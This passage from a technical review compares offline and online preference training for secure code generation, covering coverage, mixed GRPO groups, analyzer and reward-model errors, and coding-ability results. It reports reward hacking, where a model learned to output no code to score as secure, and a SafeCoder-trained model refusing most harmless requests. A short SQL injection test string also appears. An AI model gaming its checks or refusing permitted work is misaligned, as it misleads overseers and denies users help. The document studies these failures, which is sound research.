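| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
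| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked pairs better but wrote worse responses |
| Losses that compare two responses cause the gap | Train only on the winner of each pair | Gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The models are too small | Increase the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

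The first test is the most informative. Tang and colleagues shuffled the responses from an online run and used them for offline training. If they had kept the original order, offline training would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffling kept every response and label, but the policy was no longer learning from the kind of responses it was currently writing. Performance fell only when they shuffled more than a little. This is encouraging for semi-online training, which also uses slightly outdated responses.

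The coverage theory can still explain this result, even though the shuffled data contained everything the online policy had learned from. A policy trained on shuffled data develops differently from the online policy and may start writing responses that never appeared in the online run, which the stored data can't correct. Coverage in Song and colleagues' sense depends on what the new policy might write, so a dataset can cover one run well and another badly. The test does rule out the simpler explanation that online training wins only because it collects more varied data.

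The second test suggests that it matters which model wrote the training programs, as well as how good they are. The finished online policy wrote much better responses than the starting model, but training the starting model on pairs of those responses barely improved it. In a further test, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Secure and insecure programs from a stronger model may likewise teach a weaker model little if the weaker model would rarely write either.

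In the three-program example, if DPO continues until B reaches 52%, A falls to 13% and C is at 35%. The model ranks B above A, so it would get a perfect score on the stored pairs, but it still writes C about a third of the time. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the training pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Razeghi (2026) points out more generally, in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, that tests on fixed responses can miss failures that appear only when the model writes its own. A team that trains offline should therefore test new programs the model writes, rather than rely on its accuracy on held-out pairs.

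None of these experiments involved code, and the largest policy had only 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues also used an imperfect reward model, whereas a test that runs an attack can determine with near certainty whether code has the one flaw it checks for.

### When another model's data works better

On-policy data isn't always the better choice for DPO. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three chat models in two rounds. In each round, they used either responses from an existing dataset or responses that the model had written itself. The same reward model labelled both kinds, so the labels weren't a source of difference. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, adjusted for the length of the answers:

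| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing data | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing data | Existing data | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing data | Own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses | Existing data | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

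Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from existing data at first, but after one round of training on that data, its own responses became far more useful. Training in that order brought it to 33.3%, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses. Phi-2 did better with existing data throughout, but the differences are at most about two points, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

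Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. Early on, a model writes few good responses, so it learns little from comparing them and benefits from varied examples. Later it can write good responses, and the quality of the data matters more. They tested this on Zephyr with responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the existing data. In the first round, training on the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for the existing data. After a round on the existing data, training on the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for another round on the existing data.

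Sun and colleagues identified the stages by which data worked better, so the stages partly restate the results. But the researchers also offer a test that a developer can run before training. The developer uses the same reward model to compare the model's own responses with those in the dataset, and chooses the source that wins more often. For these three models, the test identified the better source for eight of the nine starting points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses.

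Sun and colleagues sampled new responses at most once per round, so they compared sources of stored data and didn't test continuous online training. Their results therefore don't overturn what Tang and colleagues found. But they do show that training a model on its own output is a poor choice when that output contains little worth preferring.

The same limit applies to secure code. If a model almost never writes parameterised queries, nearly every pair of its own programs would compare two insecure ones. DiSCo and ProSec avoid this by using GPT-4o's programs and analyzer-guided repairs. If the model already writes a secure version fairly often, the case for training on its own programs is much stronger, because the pairs then contain the mistakes it makes.

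## Which security failures does each approach reach?

Training can correct a security flaw only if some prompt can elicit the flawed code and some response to that prompt offers a better alternative. Online training generates new responses during training, but PurpCode and SecCoderX still take their prompts from a fixed list, as ProSec and DiSCo do.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 requests for sorting functions, calculators and text utilities. A policy that answers each one eight times writes 80,000 programs, which may not include a single database query. If they don't, the policy's tendency to concatenate SQL never receives a low reward, even if its responses change throughout training.

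### How often do ordinary requests invite a flaw?

Only about 0.7% of ordinary instructions triggered a detectable weakness when Xu and colleagues built ProSec. At that rate, 64% of batches of 64 prompts would contain no such instruction. Many weaknesses can occur only in a particular setting. Cross-site scripting, for example, requires a program that puts text into a web page, and most programming exercises don't involve web pages.

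ProSec's rewritten tasks induced 25 times as much vulnerable code. If both figures count the same thing, about one rewritten task in six leads to a detectable flaw, so a batch of 64 would contain about 11 such tasks.

Better prompts help both approaches because they elicit flawed programs more often. The developer can use these programs as rejected responses in offline training, and the check can penalise them as rollouts in online training. Comparing an online system that uses such prompts with an offline system that uses ordinary ones would therefore provide little evidence about online training.

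### What do the datasets cover?

The published figures look comparable but measure different things:

| Method | Security data | CWEs | Languages | Source of the CWE label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 465 pairs from GitHub | – | several | a CodeQL warning that the fix removed |
| DiSCo | 9,987 pairs | 431 | Python | the weakness named in the request to GPT-4o |
| PurpCode | 7,288 vulnerable snippets, expanded into 69,000 prompts | 90 | Python | analyzer findings in the snippets |
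| SecCoderX | 24,000 prompts | 24 | C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | labels in vulnerability detection datasets |

SafeCoder's 465 is a number of examples, while DiSCo's 431 is a number of categories. (Xu and colleagues put SafeCoder's alignment dataset at about 1,500 entries, so the 465 are probably just the part that came from the commit search.)

DiSCo has by far the most categories, but only about 23 pairs for each. SecCoderX has about 1,000 prompts per category and samples ten rollouts per prompt in each of five passes, so it scores about 50,000 programs per category. Because SecCoderX picks each task's language at random, some combinations of language and category may give the model little chance to make the mistake, such as memory errors in Python, where they rarely arise.

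The labels are not equally reliable either. Hasan and colleagues used analyzers to correct DiSCo's secure programs, but the label on an insecure program shows only which flaw they asked GPT-4o to write. Analyzers often don't detect the flaw that a model was asked to produce. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for code that broke specific security rules, CodeGuru confirmed a problem in only 12.9% of it. CodeGuru has just 131 documented detectors for Python, so it probably missed some flaws. Even so, 431 requested weaknesses are weaker evidence of coverage than 90 detected ones.

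CWE entries also vary in breadth. CWE-74 covers every kind of injection, while CWE-89 covers only SQL injection, so adding an entry to a dataset doesn't always add a new kind of mistake.

### How does PurpCode write prompts for rare rules?

Liu and colleagues started with real vulnerabilities, taking 8,005 Python snippets from a public vulnerability database and 64,685 from existing research datasets. CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in 1,934 snippets from the first group and 2,869 from the second. Most of the second group were C and C++ programs that DeepSeek-R1 had translated into Python. Only 3% of the translations contained a confirmed vulnerability, probably because many C flaws have no Python equivalent.

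These two sources covered 85 CWEs but missed rules that public code rarely breaks. For example, CodeGuru has many rules about Amazon's cloud services, including one on incomplete encryption of stored files. For each rare rule, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the rule's documentation, including code examples, and asked for a program that breaks the rule. They kept the 2,485 of 19,284 programs that CodeGuru flagged. These programs added only five CWEs but triggered 16 CodeGuru detectors that the earlier snippets had not. One CWE can include several analyzer rules, so the CWE count understates the added coverage.

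A vulnerable program is not yet a prompt. In the next step, DeepSeek-R1 receives a snippet, the rules it breaks and one of three strategies, and writes requests that should lead another model to make the same mistake. It does this over several turns, and each turn asks for prompts unlike the earlier ones. For the user lookup, the strategies might produce the following:

| Strategy | Prompts | Possible request |
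|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 26,000 | Write a function that finds a user by name, with or without a demand to build the query by string formatting |
| Continuation | 21,000 | Complete a harmless file that opens the database and reads the name |
| Editing | 21,000 | Add a search by email to a function that already concatenates its query |

The three strategies train somewhat different skills. In the continuation task, the model has to notice a risk that no one mentions. If the user demands string formatting, the model has to depart from the instructions or refuse. Some of the editing prompts are poor tests because they ask the model to repeat or partly fix vulnerable code. The analyzer then flags the answer even though the model has added no new vulnerability.

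Liu and colleagues prepared their prompts before GRPO began, using code from other sources. If the policy tends to make an unusual security mistake, a prompt will trigger it only by chance. The university red teams in the Amazon challenge could look for such mistakes directly, which may be why their conversations drew insecure code from the final model more often than CodeLMSec's prompts did.

### What if no rollout is secure?

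Even when a prompt invites the right flaw, GRPO with a binary reward needs a mixed group, which contains at least one secure program and at least one insecure one. If each rollout is secure with probability $p$, all eight in a group are secure with probability $p^8$ and all eight are insecure with probability $(1-p)^8$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

| Chance that one rollout is secure | Chance of a mixed group |
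|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% |

Larger groups raise the chance of sampling a secure program only slowly. At $p=0.001$, a developer would need about 700 rollouts for a 50% chance of sampling at least one. However, GRPO gives a rare success more weight. A single secure program in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each secure program in an evenly split group.

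The share of mixed groups depends on how the security rate varies across prompts, not only on its average. Suppose a model writes secure code 62% of the time. If every prompt has $p=0.62$, 98% of groups are mixed. If $p=1$ for 62% of the prompts and $p=0$ for the rest, no group is mixed and the model learns nothing from the reward. A developer can estimate the share of mixed groups before training by sampling several answers to each prompt.

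An offline pair avoids the problem because someone has already supplied the secure program. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

where $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. Before the first update, $m=0$ and $\sigma(-m)=0.5$, however unlikely the secure program is. A fix that the model would write once in a thousand attempts therefore gets the same initial weight as one it writes half the time. SimPO gives the rare fix more weight, because its low likelihood leaves it further short of the margin. Neither loss guarantees that the model will start writing the fix, but both at least train on it.

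Wu and colleagues take their SecCoderX results as a sign that secure coding knowledge is already latent in the models and that the right reward can draw it out. This is plausible for fixes that a model writes occasionally, but much less certain for the rarest ones, since GRPO would seldom have had an example to reward. ProSec's repairs suggest a middle case, in which the model can write the fix only after being told about the flaw. Ordinary online sampling misses that ability because the prompt doesn't mention the flaw.

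### Getting secure programs into the group

The most direct remedy is supervised training before the online stage, such as PurpCode's rule learning. If this training raises the chance of a secure answer from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of mixed groups rises from 0.8% to 34%. It supplies the missing secure programs, much as an offline pair does, and GRPO then makes them more common.

Partial credit is another option. Sijwali and Saha use it in SecureCodeRL, which trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. In their earlier tests of larger models, the best one passed every test on only 14.3% of problems, so a reward for complete success would usually be zero. About 60% of the failures produced the wrong output and another 25% produced no output, often because the program computed a value and never printed it. The functionality reward therefore rises in stages:

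| What the program does | Functionality reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6+0.4\,k/T$ |

The total reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit. On 20 test problems, the best run produced valid syntax 60% of the time, up from 45% after supervised training, and one of its programs passed at least one test. The other two reinforcement learning runs did worse than supervised training on syntax, at 15% and 25%. No run used a binary reward for comparison, so the experiment can't show that partial credit caused the improvement.

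The stages also apply only to functionality, so a group with no secure program can teach the model to write working but insecure code, as with SecureVibe's graded scale. Partial credit can move the model closer to working code, but the model can learn the security fix only if some rollout contains it.

PurpCode adjusts the batch size instead. After each step, Liu and colleagues measure $l$, the fraction of prompts whose rollouts earned different rewards. If they want $n$ useful prompts in the next step, they draw $n/l$ prompts. With $n=64$ and $l=0.4$, they draw 160. If more than 64 turn out to be useful, the update uses them all.

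Liu and colleagues compared their method with DAPO, an earlier method that keeps drawing small batches until it has enough useful prompts and discards any surplus. DAPO discarded 6,600 of 43,500 useful prompts, and each update took 694 seconds, compared with 611 for their method. The model trained with their method also scored higher on most tests, including CyberSecEval (76.6% against 74.5%) and CWEval (52% against 48%, probably a difference of one task).

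Both methods skip the prompts where every rollout fails and look for others, and neither makes a secure answer more likely on a given prompt. With $l=0.01$, PurpCode's rule would require 6,400 prompts, or 51,200 programs at eight per prompt, to make one update. The useful prompts can also be ordinary coding problems, so a batch may be full even though the hardest security tasks contribute nothing.

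The reward can also change which fixes the policy finds. When Wu and colleagues removed SecCoderX's length limits, the share of secure code fell by 5.7 points. They suspect that the limits keep the policy close to its original program, where a small patch may be enough, and that without the limits the policy has too many programs to search. Removing the structural similarity term raised the secure share by 2.0 points, so narrowing the search doesn't always help.

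### Do models learn to avoid weaknesses missing from training?

Hasan and colleagues tested this by removing from DiSCo every pair labelled with a CWE that appears in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval, another set of security prompts. They then trained StarCoder2-7B on the remaining pairs with LPO. The figures show the percentage of programs with at least one reported issue:

| StarCoder2-7B | SecurityEval | LLMSecEval |
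|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| LPO without the test CWEs | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| LPO on all of DiSCo | 11.4 | 12.6 |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement remained on both benchmarks. SafeCoder did much worse, with no consistent gain on weaknesses missing from its training data. DiSCo's breadth may explain the difference, since a model that has learned to keep user input out of shell commands may handle SQL queries the same way. The security explanation that the model writes before its code could also help by prompting the model to check for problems in general.

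Training and test were not completely separate. Hasan and colleagues removed pairs by label, but a program labelled as poor input validation can also contain an injectable query. The benchmark score counts every issue that CodeQL or Bandit reports, so some of the gain may come from weaknesses that were still in the training data. The result could also err in the other direction, because removing pairs made the dataset smaller, and some of the five- or six-point loss could come from having less data of any kind.

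The online methods have no equally direct test. CWEval covers 31 CWEs and SecCoderX's training prompts cover only 24, so at least seven CWEs in the benchmark had no dedicated training prompts, but the headline score doesn't separate them from the rest. Liu and colleagues checked PurpCode's prompts for text that overlapped with their benchmarks. This guards against repeated tasks, but different tasks could still test the same weaknesses. PurpCode's security training was in Python, and its gains in other languages show some transfer. The gain was much smaller in C than in Java, which would make sense if Python tasks teach little about memory errors.

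The closest counterpart is *Learn from Your Mistakes*, which uses a self-play method called TSP. The researchers trained models on C and C++ code covering 110 CWEs and tested them on the 40 in CodeQL's standard benchmark. CodeLlama-7B produced 27 vulnerabilities after TSP and 50 after supervised training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, supervised training raised the count from 30 to 58, while TSP lowered it to 26. The 110 training categories could easily include many of the 40 test categories, although the researchers present this as a test on unseen weaknesses. The results therefore support the claim that TSP avoids the overfitting of supervised training more strongly than the claim that it works on weaknesses missing from the training data.

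ProSec's main results don't settle the question for offline training either. Xu and colleagues chose 38 combinations of language and weakness for their test because SafeCoder's data also covered them. This allows a fair comparison of the two datasets but doesn't measure performance on weaknesses absent from both.

### Do the gains carry over to repositories and coding agents?

Most of these training prompts ask for a single function or a short program. In a repository, a flaw may depend on code in more than one file. Suppose an agent has to add a user search to an existing project and calls `build_filter(name)`, a helper in another file that builds the SQL by concatenation. The agent's own code contains no query, so a model that has learned to replace concatenated strings with placeholders has nothing to replace. To avoid the flaw, the model would have to open the helper and trace the visitor's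 input through it.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* provides some of the latest evidence on tasks of this size. The researchers ran four models in three agent programs on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python repository tasks covering 77 CWEs. They then added FALCON, which attacks the functions that the agent has changed and reports any violation back to the agent for repair, for up to five rounds. The figures are percentages of tasks accepted, averaged over the three agent programs:

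| Model | Functional tests | Security tests | Security tests after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.09 | 12.36 | 17.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.82 | 20.25 | 25.27 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.54 | 19.00 | 22.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.90 | 20.79 | 24.91 |

Models that were better at writing working code were not reliably better at writing secure code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on the functional tests was 13 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but the two models did about equally well on security.

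The same kind of repair helped far more on standalone functions. On CWEval, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of working and secure programs from 61.34% to 86.55%, a gain of 25 points, compared with 5 on SusVibes. The two benchmarks have different pass criteria, so the gains are not strictly comparable. FALCON also differs from training because it repairs code the model has already written and doesn't change the model's weights. Still, direct feedback on an attack achieved much less in repositories, so training on short functions may also lose some of its benefit there.

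Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for DiSCo, describing their security benchmarks as relatively small and easy. They suggest testing on repository tasks to see whether models become more secure without losing usefulness.

Agents also work over many turns, whereas PurpCode's GRPO stage used only single-turn prompts. In tests using requests for help with cyberattacks, PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model resisted 93.9% to 99.6% of single-turn attacks, depending on the type, but only 87.8% of attacks that built up over a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1% of the same conversations. Liu and colleagues think the single-turn training may be the cause. These tests measured whether the model would refuse to help, not whether its code was secure, but a coding agent faces a similar problem when a risky design emerges over several edits.

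SecureVibe comes closer to this setting because it trains agents on the patches they write. This online training can expose mistakes in how an agent searches a project or reuses existing code, which a stored pair of short programs cannot contain. The developer still has to choose repositories and tasks where those mistakes affect security, and the agent has to write secure patches often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

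## What happens when the security check is wrong?

Every training method described so far relies on an automatic check to tell secure programs from insecure ones, and every such check makes mistakes, either missing a flaw or flagging safe code. In offline training, these mistakes become wrong labels in a file that people can inspect before training starts. In online training, the check scores new programs throughout, and the policy becomes more likely to write whatever scored well, including insecure programs that the check passed.

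### One missed flaw and one false alarm

In the earlier user-lookup example, the model writes the concatenated query (A) 70% of the time, the parameterised query (B) 5% and the home-made escaping (C) 25%. Suppose the analyzer flags A but always passes C, because it treats any call to `replace` as making the input safe.

An offline dataset might include a pair that prefers C to A. Training on that pair makes C more common, so the mistake affects offline training too. But a reviewer or a second analyzer can find the pair before training and replace C with B, and the correction then applies to the whole run.

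In online training, B and C both receive a reward of 1, so the average reward starts at 0.30. The first update raises C's logit by 0.175 and B's by only 0.035, because the policy generates C five times as often as B. If many small updates continue until A falls to 1%, C reaches 97% and B drops to 1.6%. The analyzer then passes 99% of the programs, but the share that is actually secure has fallen by two thirds.

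A developer can also inspect rollouts, but there are far more of them. SecCoderX's settings allow up to 1.2 million programs in one run, compared with DiSCo's 10,000 pairs. Because the policy changes during training, a sample from the first day may look nothing like the programs it writes on the last day.

For a false alarm, suppose the program takes the table's name from a constant:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM " + TABLE + " WHERE name = ?", (name,))
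```

A SQL query that concatenates a fixed table name, stored in `TABLE`, is safe because no visitor can change that name, but a rule against concatenated SQL would flag it. In offline training, the program becomes the rejected example in a preference pair, and the model learns to avoid a harmless construction. In online training, every rollout that uses the construction loses the security reward, so the policy moves toward anything the rule accepts, which could be the same query with the table's name written out or a function with no query at all.

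One of Wu and colleagues' examples for SecCoderX may be a harmless false alarm. Before training, their model wrote C code that measured a string, reserved enough memory for it plus a slash, and copied it with `strcpy`. The string fits unless another part of the program lengthens it between measuring and copying. After training, the model's code measured the string once and copied exactly that many characters. The new version is slightly safer and has no drawback, so it hardly matters whether the original code should have been flagged.

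### How much did wrong labels hurt DiSCo?

When GPT-4o first wrote DiSCo's secure programs, 37.4% of them still had security issues. Hasan and colleagues trained StarCoder2-7B with LPO on four versions of the data to see how much this mattered:

| Version of DiSCo | Flagged "secure" programs in the data (%) | Insecure on SecurityEval (%) | Coding, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37.4 | 30.7 | 36.1 |
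| One round of repair | 12.7 | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0 | 11.7 | 37.9 |
| Three rounds of repair | 9.4 | 12.2 | 36.5 |

The first round of repair made a large difference, but removing the remaining flagged pairs had little further effect. A leftover issue may do little harm if it appears in both programs of a pair, because LPO's mask ignores the code they share. The one-point drop in coding ability could come from training on about an eighth less data.

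Three rounds of repair produced data with fewer warnings from CodeQL and Bandit but a worse model, because GPT-4o increasingly over-engineered its programs to satisfy the two analyzers. Repeated repair is therefore a small search for code that passes the check, even though it happens before training.

The zero in the table means only that neither analyzer reported anything. The dataset still contains flaws that both miss, along with other errors that Hasan and colleagues noticed, such as explanations that don't match the code and pairs whose two programs do different things. Researchers can audit a fixed dataset, but rerunning the same analyzers would not find these errors.

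### High scores without secure code

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues saw it in PurpCode's early runs, when the model learned to write no code at all. The analyzer correctly reported no vulnerabilities in an empty answer, but the reward wrongly counted that as success.

PurpCode's correction gives refusals 0.8 instead of the full point, but it still doesn't test whether the code does what the user asked. A program that only prints "done" would receive the full point on a security task. PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model shows no sign of having exploited this, since its CWEval score was the same before and after GRPO.

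Offline training can produce similar behaviour without any reward to exploit. Liu and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with SafeCoder. On CodeLMSec, 97.9% of its code was secure, close to PurpCode's 98.4%. But the model answered only 26.3% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, down from 90.1%, and its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. They conclude that much of SafeCoder's apparent safety comes from refusing requests.

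LPO without its regulariser also drifted toward code that analyzers could not parse. The masked loss, which left most of each program unconstrained, is a likelier cause than the reward hacking Hasan and colleagues describe, because no analyzer scored the model's new programs during training. The result can still resemble reward hacking, since analyzers find few flaws in code they can't parse. Bandit flagged nothing in the small SecureCodeRL pilot, for example, although 40% of the answers were not valid Python.

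### Analyzer or reward model?

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model instead of using an analyzer, partly because analyzers are slow and often need code that compiles. SecCoderX's reward model also takes compute, since it writes out an analysis before each verdict, with a limit of 4,096 tokens during the reward model's own reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues found that analyzers were slower and less accurate than their reward model on four vulnerability benchmarks, with similar computing power. Most of the code in these benchmarks has been taken out of its project, which puts analyzers at a disadvantage. A developer can usually trace an analyzer's mistake to a rule and change the rule, but a reward model's mistakes are harder to trace, even when its output includes an explanation.

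Wu and colleagues gave their reward model a function from TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that can write outside the memory it has reserved. The reward model correctly classified the function as vulnerable, while the model it was built from had classified it as safe. Its explanation was that the function writes to memory before checking that a batch number is small enough, but the code makes that check first. The code seems to lack a check for negative batch numbers, a problem missing from the explanation. The same explanation would apply equally to a repaired version, so the reward model might flag that too. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them.

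### Can the reward model tell a flaw from its fix?

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the check flags. SecCoderX's reward model averages 59.37% precision and 81.20% recall across the four benchmarks. On PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects, it has 50.29% precision and 80.69% recall.

What these numbers mean depends on how many of the functions are vulnerable. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) describes a paired version of PrimeVul in which every vulnerable function comes with its patched version. The test that Wu and colleagues used has 870 functions, and the recall figures they report for it all correspond to whole numbers out of 435. The classes are therefore almost certainly even, which gives a false-alarm rate of

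$$\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}=0.8069\times\frac{0.4971}{0.5029}\approx0.80$$

The reward model flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions and about 347 of the 435 patched ones, so on this test its flags are almost no help in telling whether someone has fixed the flaw.

The usual summary score, F1, can hide a check's failure to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The reward model's F1 is 61.96% on PrimeVul and 67.90% on average, while a check that flags everything would score 66.7% on a test where half the functions are vulnerable. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) compared seven models on six sets of vulnerable and patched functions. F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (+0.86), but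 only weakly with how often it judged both correctly (+0.16).

Wu and colleagues report precision and recall at several stages of the reward model's training, so the false-alarm rates can be worked out for each stage. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of vulnerable programs flagged and the second is the percentage of other programs flagged, assuming that about half of each benchmark is vulnerable:

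| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, untrained | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 35 / 35 | 59 / 51 | 81 / 80 |
| SVEN | 64 / 33 | 71 / 38 | 84 / 61 |
| ProSec | 77 / 46 | 74 / 42 | 89 / 68 |
| R2Vul | 46 / 21 | 47 / 16 | 71 / 27 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO helped the reward model generalise, because recall and F1 rose. But the gap between the two numbers narrowed on three of the benchmarks and widened only on R2Vul, which also supplied the training examples for this stage. On the other benchmarks, GRPO mainly made the model flag more code.

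Giving the reward model the CWE to check for raised its average F1 from 63.98% to 67.90%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the results without the hint are identical to two decimal places for SVEN and R2Vul, which suggests a copying error.

Some of the training labels were also wrong. Wu and colleagues chose CrossVul and their other datasets partly for low label noise, but *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which only 47.8% of the functions that CrossVul labels vulnerable actually were. Such datasets label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although many fixes also change harmless code nearby. PrimeVul's labels are 86% to 92% accurate, so label errors can't explain most of the false alarms on PrimeVul.

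Even so, the reward model did help SecCoderX somewhat. When Wu and colleagues removed the security reward, the share of secure code on CyberSecEval fell from 69.4% to 60.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.5%. On CWEval, which runs the code, it fell from 38.7% to 36.1%, a difference of three tasks out of 119. Half of the improvement over the untrained model remained on that benchmark. The reward model may be better at spotting familiar patterns in short programs than the subtle differences in PrimeVul's pairs.

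### Which errors average out?

Suppose the check misses half of all insecure programs at random, so that A and C each pass half the time. The first push on each program's logit is then exactly half of what it would be with a perfect check:

| Program | Perfect check | Misses half of insecure programs at random | Always misses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concatenated | −0.0350 | −0.0175 | −0.2100 |
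| B, parameterised | +0.0475 | +0.0238 | +0.0350 |
| C, home-made escaping | −0.0125 | −0.0063 | +0.1750 |

More generally, suppose the check passes secure programs with probability $a$ and insecure ones with probability $b$, whatever else they contain. Let $s_k$ be 1 if program $k$ is secure and 0 if not, and let $\bar s$ be the share of the policy's programs that are secure. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push is

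$$(a-b)\,p_k\,(s_k-\bar s)$$

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction, so the policy can still learn from enough rollouts. The errors scale the signal by $a-b$, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. For SecCoderX's reward model, this factor is about 0.23 on SVEN and 0.01 on PrimeVul. At SVEN's rates, the difference in average reward between secure and vulnerable programs reaches two standard errors with about 28 programs of each kind. At PrimeVul's rates, it would take about 15,000 of each.

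Random label errors average out offline too. If 10% of the pairs have their labels swapped, the first DPO step is on average 80% as large as it would be with correct labels.

When the check always misses C, more rollouts only reinforce the mistake. Language models seem to make many errors of this kind. Of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 64 gave the vulnerable and patched functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. Each verdict was already the majority of three answers, so asking again is unlikely to solve the problem.

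A model's internal activations may provide a better signal. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on them, and it scored the vulnerable function above its patched version in 78% of pairs of similar length. GRPO only needs to compare rollouts within a group, so a ranking like this could suit it. But the classifier responds to the code that patches add, so a policy might learn to add checks whether or not the program needs them.

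### Testing with the same kind of check

If the same analyzer supplies the training signal and the final grade, its blind spots distort both. In the example where the analyzer always passes C, the developer would report 99% secure code. DiSCo, ProSec and PurpCode all have this overlap. For PurpCode, Liu and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's pattern rules with CodeGuru because they considered CodeGuru more accurate.

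Testing with a different analyzer helps only with flaws that the second analyzer can detect. It doesn't help with refusals and empty functions, which any analyzer will pass. That is how SafeCoder could do so well on CodeLMSec and so badly on CWEval.

Wu and colleagues found a similar split with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. SafeCoder raised the share of secure code on CyberSecEval from 61.5% to 67.9% but lowered it on CWEval from 33.6% to 19.5%. ProSec raised the CyberSecEval share to 69.3% and lowered the CWEval share to 27.4%, while SecCoderX improved both. Nearly all the programs that count as secure on CWEval also work, so broken code probably lowers the security score too. The drops on CWEval therefore don't necessarily mean that the models wrote more vulnerabilities.

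Running the code avoids several of these problems. A functional test rejects the empty function, and a well-chosen attack shows that C is vulnerable even if its escaping looks convincing. A safe program that contains a suspicious pattern passes because the attack fails.

These tests can still be systematically wrong if the attacks are too narrow. Suppose the security test tries only `' OR '1'='1` and checks whether the database returns other users' rows. Program C puts backslashes before the quotation marks, so SQLite rejects the query as a syntax error and returns no rows. C passes the test, and online training makes the model write it more often. Adding `' OR 1=1 --` to the test would catch the flaw, because C returns the whole table for that input.

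## Which approach keeps the model's coding ability?

The most direct comparison of coding ability comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested their online system, SecCoderX, against two offline methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, on three models. SecCoderX mostly kept or improved the models' coding ability, while the offline methods often reduced it. But the three methods also differ in data, reward and loss, so the comparison alone can't show that online sampling caused the difference.

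### SecCoderX against ProSec and SafeCoder

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems with stricter tests than the originals. Wu and colleagues sampled programs at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the model assigns it. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | HumanEval+ pass@1 | HumanEval+ pass@10 | MBPP+ pass@1 | MBPP+ pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
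| CodeLlama-7B, none | 25.98 | 57.32 | 37.57 | 67.20 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 25.98 | 34.76 | 38.73 | 47.88 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 34.88 | 68.90 | 47.41 | 70.37 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SecCoderX | 28.29 | 59.15 | 42.12 | 62.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, none | 75.00 | 90.85 | 57.75 | 82.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, ProSec | 68.84 | 81.71 | 55.74 | 67.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, SafeCoder | 54.33 | 83.54 | 49.55 | 74.07 |
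| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, SecCoderX | 77.74 | 92.68 | 61.53 | 83.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, none | 79.88 | 92.68 | 64.95 | 84.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ProSec | 59.51 | 77.44 | 64.10 | 76.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder | 62.07 | 89.63 | 54.18 | 76.46 |
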